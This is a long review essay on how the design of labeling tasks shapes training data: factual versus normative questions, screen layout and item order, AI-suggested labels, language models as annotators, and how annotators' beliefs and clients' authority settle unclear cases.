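The pet code barred a dog that was large, was not well groomed or appeared aggressive. In an invented example, 20 annotators in the factual condition see a photograph of a shaggy, fairly large dog. Eight call it large, five call it badly groomed and two think it looks aggressive. Three people tick two features each, so 12 people tick at least one. The program therefore records a violation for 12 of the 20 annotators, or 60%, although no more than eight ticked any single feature. Twenty other annotators read the pet code, and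 eight of them, or 40%, say that the dog violates it. A majority vote would therefore bar the dog under the factual labels but admit it under the normative ones.

The two figures should match, apart from chance. Each person's ticks go through the rule separately, so people who saw the dog the same way and applied the rule as written would also have produced about 12 violations. In the real data, however, the share of annotators finding a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher with factual labels for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Regardless of direction, the shares differed by about 20 points for meals and dogs and about 10 for clothing and comments. The directional figures are better evidence, because two groups of 20 people will differ by several points on most doubtful objects by chance.

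The team also tested each object separately. The share of objects that people judged significantly differently depending on the question ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals whose factual labels showed at least 20% disagreement, it was 63.3%. The figure for comments is weak evidence on its own, since a test at this threshold can flag up to 5% of objects even when nothing differs. Better evidence that the question matters for comments is the average difference across all 2,000, which was small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

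### Benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the object the benefit of the doubt. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed it, whereas someone who wrongly finds a violation may harm its owner. A little decision theory shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose an annotator thinks that a dog is large with probability $p$. Let $c_1$ be the cost of saying yes when the true answer is no, and $c_2$ the cost of saying no when the true answer is yes. Saying yes has the lower expected cost when

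$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the annotator should say yes when they are more than 50% sure. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, the threshold rises to about 67%. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then tick "large" on a factual form but find no violation under the pet code, even though their belief about the dog is the same in both cases.

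The pattern of answers fits this account. The gap was usually widest for objects people found hard to judge, as it should be if only close calls change. For 11 of the 12 features across the four rules, people were also less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging a violation. But the experiment did not measure how sure annotators were or how they weighed mistakes. *Study*, an MIT News article by Zewe, quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

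The paper tested several rival explanations. The most obvious is that people who read the rule know more about the situation. "High skin exposure" may mean one thing at a party and another in an office. So a third group gave factual labels after learning the context, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether the dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. Their labels still differed from the normative ones in all four settings, and for as many as half of the most disputed objects. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the factual labels. For comments, it widened the gap, raising the share of significantly different objects from about 4% to 10%. Knowing the setting therefore doesn't explain the result, though these annotators still didn't know that anyone would use their answers to find violations.

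Asking whether an object complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before them. The team ran both checks on only part of the data, which makes a small effect easier to miss. The gap also remained after the team controlled for age and gender, which it knew for only some participants.

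Carelessness might account for part of the gap. If people tick a feature by mistake 5% of the time, a harmless dog has a 14% chance of being marked with at least one of three features ($1 - 0.95^3$), compared with 5% for a single question about violation. This can't be the whole explanation, because annotators in both conditions answered the three feature questions and their answers differed. People may also consider what a rule is for. Someone who thinks the pet code exists to prevent noise and danger may excuse a large, placid dog. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgments of violations follow both a rule's text and its purpose, as human intuitions do. An experiment that varied the stakes while keeping the rule's purpose fixed could help separate this explanation from benefit of the doubt.

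### Models trained on each kind of label

The team then trained image and text models on either factual or normative labels and tested them on objects kept out of training, always using the normative labels as the correct answers. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often.

Switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy by about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training and validation data. For comments, a small language model improved by 5.54% when trained on normative labels instead of factual ones. Switching to a larger model while keeping the factual labels gained only 2.12%. The figures for comments varied considerably between training runs, and some tests found no significant difference. The models had already learned from other datasets, so they may not have needed many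 of the new examples for these tasks, which could partly explain why discarding so much data did no more harm.

The factual models were scored against normative labels, so they were bound to lose some accuracy. Counting that loss as error assumes that direct human judgment is the right target. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that it is the right target when a system is supposed to reproduce people's decisions, and they note that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. They leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first. For some rules, leniency would be a fault. If a meal policy exists to protect children with diabetes, a school may well prefer to count doubtful meals as violations.

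Companies disclose little about their labels, so it is hard to establish how often developers train models on factual labels and then use those models to enforce rules. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice. Their examples are a system that checks clothing on construction sites, software that monitors online exams, and Perspective, the comment-scoring service.

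The experiment's conditions limit how far its results generalize. The rules were invented and the judgments had no real consequences, so the gap could be larger or smaller when a finding does. All 3,373 participants came from one crowdsourcing platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and lived in the United States or Canada. The team picked objects in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so an ordinary stream of photographs or comments would contain fewer close calls. Zewe reports that the researchers hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, and to test whether a little extra training on normative labels would correct a model trained on factual ones.

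### Where the two papers disagree

The two distinctions can be combined. Take a rule against large dogs, and suppose the guidelines include a size chart.

| | Factual question | Normative question |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive annotation | Does this dog look large to you? | In your view, does this dog break the rule? |
| Prescriptive annotation | According to the chart, is this dog large? | According to the chart, does this dog break the rule? |

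Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual. They consider whether a post is hateful, or meets the criteria for hate speech, to be a question about a feature, even if the answer is subjective. This classification fits the experiment with the tweets, in which no annotator read that hateful posts broke a rule. It applies less clearly when companies collect prescriptive labels to enforce content policies, as Röttger and colleagues recommend, because under such a policy a post that meets the criteria is a violation.

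Röttger and colleagues would have a platform write detailed guidelines and ask annotators whether each post meets them. Balagopalan and colleagues would have it ask whether each post violates the policy, and they expect labels about criteria to produce a model that is too harsh. They disagree about whose judgment the label should record. Suppose an annotator allows a borderline post that the guidelines, read strictly, forbid. That label is a mistake if the aim is to encode the policy as written, but it is the information the model needs if the aim is to reproduce how people judge violations.

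Neither experiment can distinguish between them, because neither team varied both things. The pet code did not define how big a "large" dog is, so the people applying it had about as little guidance as the control group, which had a one-sentence definition of hate speech. A size chart would leave fewer close calls, and the gap between factual and normative labels might shrink or disappear. Testing this would require labels for the same objects in all four cells of the table.

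### The same questions for model annotators

Since these two experiments, teams have handed much of this labeling to language models, or "model annotators". *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) argues that prescriptive guidelines matter even more for them, because a model can't stop to ask what an ambiguous guideline means or discuss it with colleagues. Recent studies have more often extended the two experiments to models than repeated them with people.

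Wessel and colleagues had both people and four models rate articles using their definitions of media bias. Changing the definition usually shifted the models' ratings more than people's. For gender bias, the largest gap between two definitions was 0.34 points among people, 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.96 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, but only because it gave almost every article the lowest rating. They suspect that people apply a general idea of bias regardless of the definition, whereas models follow the wording more literally. That makes a model useful to a team that has chosen its definition carefully, but risky if the team copied one without thinking about it. Checking one model against another may not expose the problem, because GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings agreed closely on which articles were more biased but agreed much less with people's.

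Models can also be sensitive to wording that had no detectable effect on people. Swapping "violation" for "compliance" did not significantly change the human judgments about dogs and meals. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that models favour "no", by an amount that varies with the model and the language, and recommends asking each question in opposing wordings. It isn't always obvious which words matter. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked models either what each person "should" get, with the model as sole decision maker, or what each was "likely" to get in the real world. It calls these questions "normative" and "descriptive", using the terms in another sense again. Deleting "should" changed almost nothing, because the phrase about the decision maker already defined the task. Deleting "likely" nearly erased the difference between one model's two sets of answers,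 reducing the study's measure of separation from 0.51 to 0.06.

The closest parallel to the pet code comes from checklists. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade 160 answers and summaries, half of which human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. The model passed 81% of the faithful ones when asked for an overall verdict, but only 41% when a response had to pass all of ten yes-or-no checks. When the team presented the same checks as a paragraph to consider as a whole, it passed 75%. The arithmetic resembles that of the careless annotator, because ten checks that each independently fail 5% of good responses by mistake will together pass only about 60% of them. One check ruled out any conclusion that went beyond what the source directly supported. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it, as these answers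 often had to combine several passages.

However, checklists are not always harsher. In the same study, switching between a checklist and a paragraph made almost no difference to how security reports were graded, and the content of the checks mattered far more. A harsher result is also not always worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined how well models notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The best judge that gave one overall verdict scored 0.634, while a method that checked about 62 facts one by one scored 0.817. An overall verdict can be lenient because the annotator never looked at a point, and itemised questions help with that problem. It can also be lenient because the annotator weighed a doubtful point and let it go, which itemised questions can make worse.

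Asking a model the same question as human annotators, word for word, doesn't guarantee the same labels either. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave models the question and definitions that crowdworkers had used to rate comments on news sites. The crowdworkers had labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% toxic in a smaller sample. Much of the difference between Haiku and the crowdworkers came from comments that address someone directly. Among comments that the crowdworkers considered harmless, Haiku labeled as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

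## How layout, order and answer options change the label

Two teams can give annotators the same definition of hate speech and still collect different labels because of design choices that few people would see as part of defining hate speech. One team might put all its questions about a tweet on a single screen while the other asks them one at a time. A team might also show the worst tweets first, leave out a "don't know" button, or fill in a suggested answer.

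### Why the screen matters

Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that labeling is similar enough to a web survey to have the same problems. In the model they use, a person answering a question has to understand it, recall relevant information, combine that into a judgment, and map the judgment onto the available answers. An annotator might have trouble with the last step after judging a tweet "nasty, but not really about any group" if no answer option fits that judgment.

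Answering questions carefully is tiring, so people often settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that people who are told to select all the options that apply don't read all of them. Separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each option, but some people tend to say yes to anything, and some learn to say no when a "yes" brings up further questions. People also seldom click on a definition, especially if they think they already know the word, so two projects can have identical definitions but annotators may read them in only one.

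Earlier questions and items also affect later answers. A mildly rude tweet may look harmless after a vicious one (a contrast effect), or it may seem worse by association (an assimilation effect). Opinions are especially susceptible because people often form them only when asked. Labeling may be more susceptible than an ordinary survey because annotators answer the same question about one item after another and get bored. Using a language model as the annotator doesn't avoid order effects. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list a preference for the first option among the biases that language models share with people.

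### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how much the screen design changes the labels when the definitions stay the same. They had 917 American crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each worker to one of five designs. All workers read the same tutorial and could reopen the definitions at any time. A tweet could receive both labels, and three workers labeled each tweet in each design.

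| Design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen: tick hate speech, offensive language or both, or choose neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes: up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

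The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It yielded about 600 fewer hate speech labels, out of roughly 9,000 judgments, than the two-pass design that began with hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect that teams also use the single screen most often, because it needs the fewest clicks.

Kern and colleagues offer several explanations but can't separate them. The hate speech button came first in the list, so annotators may have chosen it without considering the rest. On its own, that should have made hate speech labels more common, yet they were rarer than in any other design. A habit of choosing only one button fits better, because a tweet that was both hateful and offensive would then lose one of its labels. Seeing the two labels together may also have made annotators think more about the difference between them. The researchers regret not including a version with the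 buttons reversed.

In the two-pass designs, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second pass. The drop was 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Fatigue could explain this, but the study did not test for it.

The team also took the most common of the three answers for each tweet and compared these across designs. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63–0.66 between the single screen and the other designs, and 0.70–0.74 among the others. For hate speech it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Much of this disagreement would have occurred anyway, because different people labeled the tweets in each design. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators who labeled the same items again changed their answers on more than 25% of them. Comparing two groups that used the same design would have shown how much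 disagreement to expect from these causes alone. However, the single-screen labels for offensive language agreed less with the other designs' labels than those did with each other, which suggests that the screen also had an effect.

The tweets were also harder to label than usual. Kern and colleagues drew 3,000 from an existing dataset and deliberately included many on which the three original annotators had disagreed (1,925, by the published counts). The design of the labeling task would probably matter less with a typical collection of tweets.

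### What the models learned

The team trained a separate set of models on the labels from each design, using BERT, an older language model that is easy to adapt to classification. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and on negative labels, so guessing scores 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five designs, the models scored between 0.772 and 0.802 for offensive language and between 0.681 and 0.704 for hate speech. The models trained on labels from the single screen scored lowest for offensive language.

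Models trained on labels from one screen design scored no better on that design's test labels than models trained on another design's labels. If each design had given "hate speech" a distinct meaning, models trained and tested on the same design should have scored best.

One possible reason is that the screen mainly changed how readily annotators applied a label, and had less effect on which tweets seemed worst. The hate speech scores fit this explanation. The single-screen models had the second-lowest balanced accuracy (0.690) but the highest AUC (0.806, against 0.794–0.803 for the rest). AUC depends only on how a model ranks the tweets, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for applying the label. So these models apparently ranked tweets about as well as the others but were less likely to label one as hate speech.

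For offensive language, though, the screen design clearly affected the models. Predictions from the four designs with separate questions agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.86–0.90), but less well with those from the single screen (0.68–0.75). This difference remained even though averaging over many tweets had removed much of the noise in individual labels.

Kern and colleagues concluded that no design was clearly superior, and that is the safer conclusion. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter treat the higher scores from separate screens as evidence of better training data, and the 2026 course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter presents a gain of two percentage points in balanced accuracy as coming "just from changing instrument". But four-fifths of the pooled test labels came from designs that separated the questions, which puts models trained on single-screen labels at a disadvantage if they learned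 a different standard. Nobody had checked any of the labels against an independent measure of hate speech.

### Question order and tweet order

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by largely the same researchers, which found that the order of questions matters. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes how 1,007 annotators labeled 20 tweets. Some chose among "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". Others answered up to two yes-or-no questions, and saw the second only if they gave a particular answer to the first. The table uses the percentages that Kern and colleagues cite, with the last column calculated from the other two.

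| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three answers | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; if no, offensive language | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; if yes, hate speech | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Asking about hate speech first increased the number of hate speech labels, but asking about offensive language first did not increase the number of offensive language labels. This may be because some annotators chose answers that let them skip the second question. They could skip it by answering yes when the hate speech question came first, and by answering no when the offensive language question came first. In both versions, the answer that let them skip it was more common than in the other two designs.

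The branching also changed what the labels could record. An annotator who thought a tweet was hateful but not offensive (such as a politely worded call to deport an ethnic group) had no way to label it hateful when the offensive-language question came first. The experiment can't separate this effect from annotator laziness or the question order itself. Whatever the cause, a team that added the follow-up only to save time would have changed what "hate speech" means in its dataset.

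The order of the tweets may matter even more. Annotators labeled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the evidence for this contrast effect preliminary, and 20 tweets is a small sample. If the effect holds up, each label partly reflects how a tweet compares with the ones before it, and a model trained on single tweets doesn't have those earlier tweets as input.

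Labels can also drift during a task regardless of the preceding items. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. They might have grown tired or become used to the language.

Shuffling the tweets separately for each annotator prevents one sequence from affecting everybody's labels in the same way, but individual labels still depend on the tweets that came before them. Shuffling also conflicts with active learning, a common way to save money in which an algorithm picks the next items to label that would help the model most. The algorithm therefore also sets the order, regardless of how it affects annotators.

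### Ties, scales and "don't know"

The 2022 experiment also gave half its annotators a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This offers some reassurance to teams that worry that annotators will use the button to avoid thinking. The button may still be useful for other tasks. In the X-ray dataset, for example, radiologists' reports left far more than 3% of some diagnoses uncertain.

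Leaving out a "tie" option can make random choices look like preferences. Suppose three annotators must each choose the better of two equally good summaries. If they choose at random, majority voting still produces a winner, and the vote is unanimous a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). A "tie" button would let annotators record that the summaries were equally good, although some would also press it to avoid reading closely. Discarding undecided answers afterwards also makes the dataset look more clear-cut than the cases annotators saw.

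Annotators who rate the quality of summaries from 1 to 7 may use the numbers differently. Suppose two people rank three summaries in the same order, but one scores them 3, 4 and 5 and the other scores them 5, 6 and 7. If the team counts 5 or more as "good", the two agree on only one summary. The midpoint is also ambiguous, since a 4 can mean "average", "good in some ways and bad in others" or "no idea", and a model trained on the numbers treats all three the same.

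### Suggested answers

Many teams now have a language model suggest labels and ask people to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, and marked which of seven themes each excerpt contained. They saw either no suggestions, a list of suggested labels, the same list marked as coming from AI, or suggestions already highlighted among the answers.

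People who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, and the distribution of labels changed significantly. They also felt more confident. The suggestions did not make labeling faster. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

The language models' measured performance rose when the team used the assisted labels as ground truth, as expected if those labels included the models' own suggestions. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since a suggestion can remind a worker of a theme they overlooked, but the experiment had no independent answer key to check this. Assisted workers did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task. However, the team had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so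 the results are unlikely to show whether people defer to a model on ambiguous excerpts.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures, supposedly produced by an AI, against tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, which made participants' mistakes easier to count. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one.

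Having to type a correction changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. They flagged fewer figures, missing more real errors but rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. People who distrusted AI caught more errors, although the study observed this attitude rather than varying it. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

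The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definition of a valid figure. The definition was at the bottom of every screen. Human checking therefore worked worst when the model's suggestion followed a different operationalization from the one the team had written down.

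One way to limit this influence is to show annotators the machine's contribution only after they have answered. For *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of messages that AI agents had drafted on a user's behalf. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. After submitting their answers, they saw an AI-written list of the information in each message, which made no judgment about privacy, and could revise their answers. This protects the initial answer from anchoring, but not the revised one. A team that stores both can see how often people changed their answers and in which direction.

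The layout still affected another label in that dataset, "omits relevant information". Annotators saw the two messages but not the full records the agent had worked from, so they largely judged whether one message omitted something by comparing it with the other. The label thus came close to meaning "leaves out something the other message includes". If both messages left out the same crucial fact, annotators were unlikely to notice.

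### Compared with changing the question

The share of positive labels differed by at most about 7 percentage points across Kern and colleagues' five versions of the labeling screen. Changing the question can have a larger effect. Asking about features instead of violations changed the result by up to 20 points, depending on the rule, and showing people Twitter's definition raised support for banning tweets by 15 points. The 18-point effect of tweet order is similar in size, but the evidence for it is much weaker. No study here varied both the question and the layout for the same items, so this ranking is tentative.

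A team can also deal with many layout effects with less effort by using several designs in one project, as Kern and colleagues suggest, so that the labels don't all depend on one screen. Averaging across designs doesn't necessarily make the labels more valid, but comparing the labels from each design shows how much they depend on it. Mixing two different questions would be a poor remedy, because the team would be averaging answers about different things.

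Suggested labels need more caution than their effect on any one annotator might indicate. If five people see the same wrong suggestion, they are likely to make similar mistakes, which a majority vote won't remove. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on quality, will also rise and make the labels look better.

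## How annotators and their managers settle unclear cases

A team chooses its categories, question and labeling interface before labeling starts, but annotators eventually encounter items that these choices don't cover. For example, the guidelines may say that slurs are toxic without mentioning comments that quote a slur in order to condemn it. How the annotator handles such a comment, and how other people react, helps determine what "toxic" means in the dataset.

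### From a guess to an unwritten rule

The annotator can guess, ask someone, skip the comment if the software allows it, or copy the label that a similar comment got last week. Suppose the comment quotes a slur, the annotator guesses "toxic", and a reviewer accepts the label without explanation. The reviewer may believe that slurs are toxic even in quotation marks, may have found the rest of the comment rude, or may have been in a hurry. The annotator learns only that the label was accepted, labels the next quoted slur the same way, and tells a colleague to do the same. A few weeks later the whole team labels quoted slurs as toxic, although nobody decided that they should.

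A rule that emerges partway through labeling also leaves two standards in one dataset. If 50 comments quote slurs and annotators adopt the rule halfway through, they label about 25 by individual guesswork and the other 25 by the rule. Agreement between annotators will rise at that point, but the change will not appear in the guidelines.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how annotation companies handle questions about unclear cases. They spent several weeks at one company in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia in 2019, and drew on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that annotators usually bring a question to a reviewer, who may take it to the team leader, then to the quality assurance department, and finally to a contact at the client's company. At both companies, staff more often passed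 questions upward than discussed them with colleagues. Nobody recorded who had settled a question or why.

Researchers disagree about whether the labels given to unclear cases depend mainly on annotators' backgrounds and beliefs or on the authority of the people who pay for the labeling.

### Annotators' beliefs

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, such as one claiming that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Participants then answered questions about their identity, politics and attitudes. The table shows how strongly these answers correlated with their average ratings of those five posts.

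| Attitude or politics | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Participants' racist beliefs and their ratings of how racist the posts were shared about a third of their variation (the square of the correlation). Race itself made less difference. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. The relevant beliefs also depended on the text. For posts that merely contained swear words, traditionalism had the strongest association (0.25) with finding them offensive.

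A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research, but part of it may be almost true by definition. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities, and someone who agrees with a post that plays down racism will not call it racist. Averaging over five posts also produces higher correlations than single labels would, because chance variation partly cancels out. Sap and colleagues therefore ran a second study that was closer to ordinary labeling, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations with racist beliefs and with concern about hate speech were in the same direction as before, but the association with free speech was weaker and only bordered on significance.

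### How much background explains

Later studies have tried to measure how much of the variation in labels is associated with annotators' demographics. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed a dataset in which six people judged whether each tweet was related to sexism. The tweets accounted for most of the variance in the labels, and the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8%.

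That small percentage doesn't show that annotators' background is unimportant in unclear cases, because most tweets in most datasets are clear. Suppose equal numbers of men and women label 100 tweets. Everyone agrees that 45 are sexist and 45 are not, and on the other ten all the women say "sexist" and all the men say "not sexist". Gender then explains every disagreement. But each woman has labeled 55 tweets sexist and each man 45, and this difference in overall rates accounts for only 1% of the variance in the labels. The tweets account for 90%. The remaining 9% shows up only if the analysis lets the effect of gender vary from tweet to tweet, and Mohammadi and colleagues estimated only overall tendencies.

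In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) allowed the effects of annotator characteristics to vary with the text. They examined four datasets of harmful language with more than 8,000 annotators in total. In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words made more difference to ratings the older the annotator was. Across the four datasets, they found that annotators' attitudes mattered a good deal, but the patterns varied so much that they warn against generalizing from one dataset to another.

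An earlier analysis of the same offensiveness data found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues did not, and they suggest this is because their model allows for some individuals being stricter than others. The dataset has about 13,000 ratings from 262 people, or 50 each. If one strict 60-year-old rates 50 comments, an analysis that treats the ratings as independent will count 50 pieces of evidence that older people are strict, instead of one. Their method is also designed to push small and uncertain effects toward zero, so it can miss modest differences between groups.

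Demographics also seem to be of limited help in predicting individual annotators' labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named for the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of a group, tested whether information such as age and gender helps a model predict each annotator's labels. Maurer and colleagues count work of this kind among the studies that offer no convincing evidence that it does. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that demographics helped somewhat, but that a model could predict people's toxicity ratings well without them, using survey answers and previous ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies credited demographics with better predictions without checking whether knowing which annotator gave each label would help as much. It adds that group differences seem to be largest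 when the text is about the group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments.

Recruiting equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee a range of views on sexism. A team would learn more about those views by asking annotators a few questions about their attitudes, as Sap and colleagues recommend.

### The client's authority

Miceli and colleagues think that research on annotators' beliefs overlooks the people above them. Their clearest example comes from an annotation company in Buenos Aires that was competing for a large client. Its workers had to count and classify the vehicles that drove into a gas station in a 60-minute video. Unusually, the client had supplied no categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst met and agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they counted, annotators proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks,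 and the leader and the analyst approved them. The group also wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

Here the team worried about what the client wanted instead of using their own judgment to settle what the labels meant. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. The reviewer recalled an earlier project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client told the team, "No, that's all wrong!" She concluded that she had been wrong all along and didn't consider that two reasonable people had read the same instructions differently.

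Cost also shaped the labels. Each annotator counted only one category to save time, and the analyst expected the client to refuse to pay for a second count. This arrangement is risky when categories overlap. An SUV is counted twice if both the person counting cars and the person counting SUVs include it, and missed if each leaves it to the other.

Annotators at a company in Sofia labeled faces for a client in what looked like private phone photos. They had to mark each person as male or female, place them in an age band, and choose an ethnicity from "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The list had no obvious category for Middle Eastern faces, although the annotators were themselves refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The age bands put 16-year-olds in both "boys or girls" and "men or women". The annotator who managed the project found it easy and said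 nobody had asked him a question about it. When the researchers doubted that they could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The company's founder told the researchers that in cases of doubt "we usually obey everything that they [the clients] say".

Miceli and colleagues interpret this using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that people come to see as natural. *Discipline and Label* extends the argument internationally, since many annotators live in poorer countries and apply social categories from richer ones, with little opportunity to question them.

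The fieldwork shows convincingly that clients made the final decisions. The claim that annotators had absorbed the clients' view is harder to test because, under the theory, an annotator's objection to a category is evidence of imposition, and silence is evidence that the imposition succeeded. A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that annotators agreed with the labels. The researchers report that clients' labels mostly matched what annotators saw anyway, and people will label a bus as a bus without pressure from a client. The researchers also picked companies with traditional management because they expected the hierarchy to be easier to trace there, so their findings don't show how often authority determines what labels mean elsewhere, for instance among crowdworkers who never meet a manager.

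### What would separate the two explanations

Each side studied a setting that was likely to support its own explanation. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions, with no detailed definitions and no reviewer, which left annotators free to label according to their beliefs. They point out that detailed definitions, or hiring annotators with similar politics, might reduce the variation, though some datasets made this way still show bias against African American English. Miceli and colleagues observed a strict hierarchy but did not measure annotators' attitudes or compare labels from annotators with different attitudes.

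Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines suggests that written instructions can override much of annotators' own judgment. But it did not measure their beliefs or include a reviewer, so it doesn't show whose views settle the cases the guidelines leave open.

A better test would vary both the annotators' beliefs and the reviewer's feedback. Suppose two groups with opposite views on free speech label comments that quote slurs, and one group initially calls 70% of them toxic and the other 30%. A reviewer then rejects every "toxic" label from half of each group and accepts every one from the other half. Beliefs matter more if the 40-point gap between the groups persists despite the feedback, and authority matters more if the gap closes and the labels follow the reviewer. The team could then stop the reviews and keep collecting labels. Annotators who had only been complying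 should drift back toward their original answers, whereas those who had come to see the reviewer's standard as natural should keep to it. A general drift back would count against the idea of symbolic power.

Both explanations can be true of the same dataset, because reviewers and clients have beliefs too. If a single reviewer decides that quoted slurs are toxic and 20 annotators follow, a comparison of the annotators will find high agreement and almost no effect of background, even though the labels depend on one person's opinion. In a hierarchy, surveying annotators' attitudes could therefore miss the person whose attitudes matter most. Statistical methods that separate annotators' errors from differences in interpretation would also miss that person's influence, since everyone gives the same answer.

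### Domain experts

When doctors or lawyers label data, they may be better able to judge the labels than the person paying for them. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) examined labeling teams that relied on domain experts and found three patterns in how they designed ground truth: principled, iterative and improvisational. Broadly, a team can settle its labeling scheme in advance, revise it between rounds, or make it up as cases arise.

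Three pathologists labeling growths as benign or malignant would treat an unclear case differently depending on which of these ways they work. If they are committed to a published grading scheme, they will apply its closest criterion, and outsiders will at least be able to look up the reason for the label. If they work in rounds, they can add a "borderline" category, but must then go back over the slides they have already labeled. If they improvise, the most senior of them may say "malignant" and the others will remember it the next time. Improvising is the quickest method and the most likely to leave an unwritten rule. It also brings back hierarchy, though the authority now comes from seniority rather than payment.

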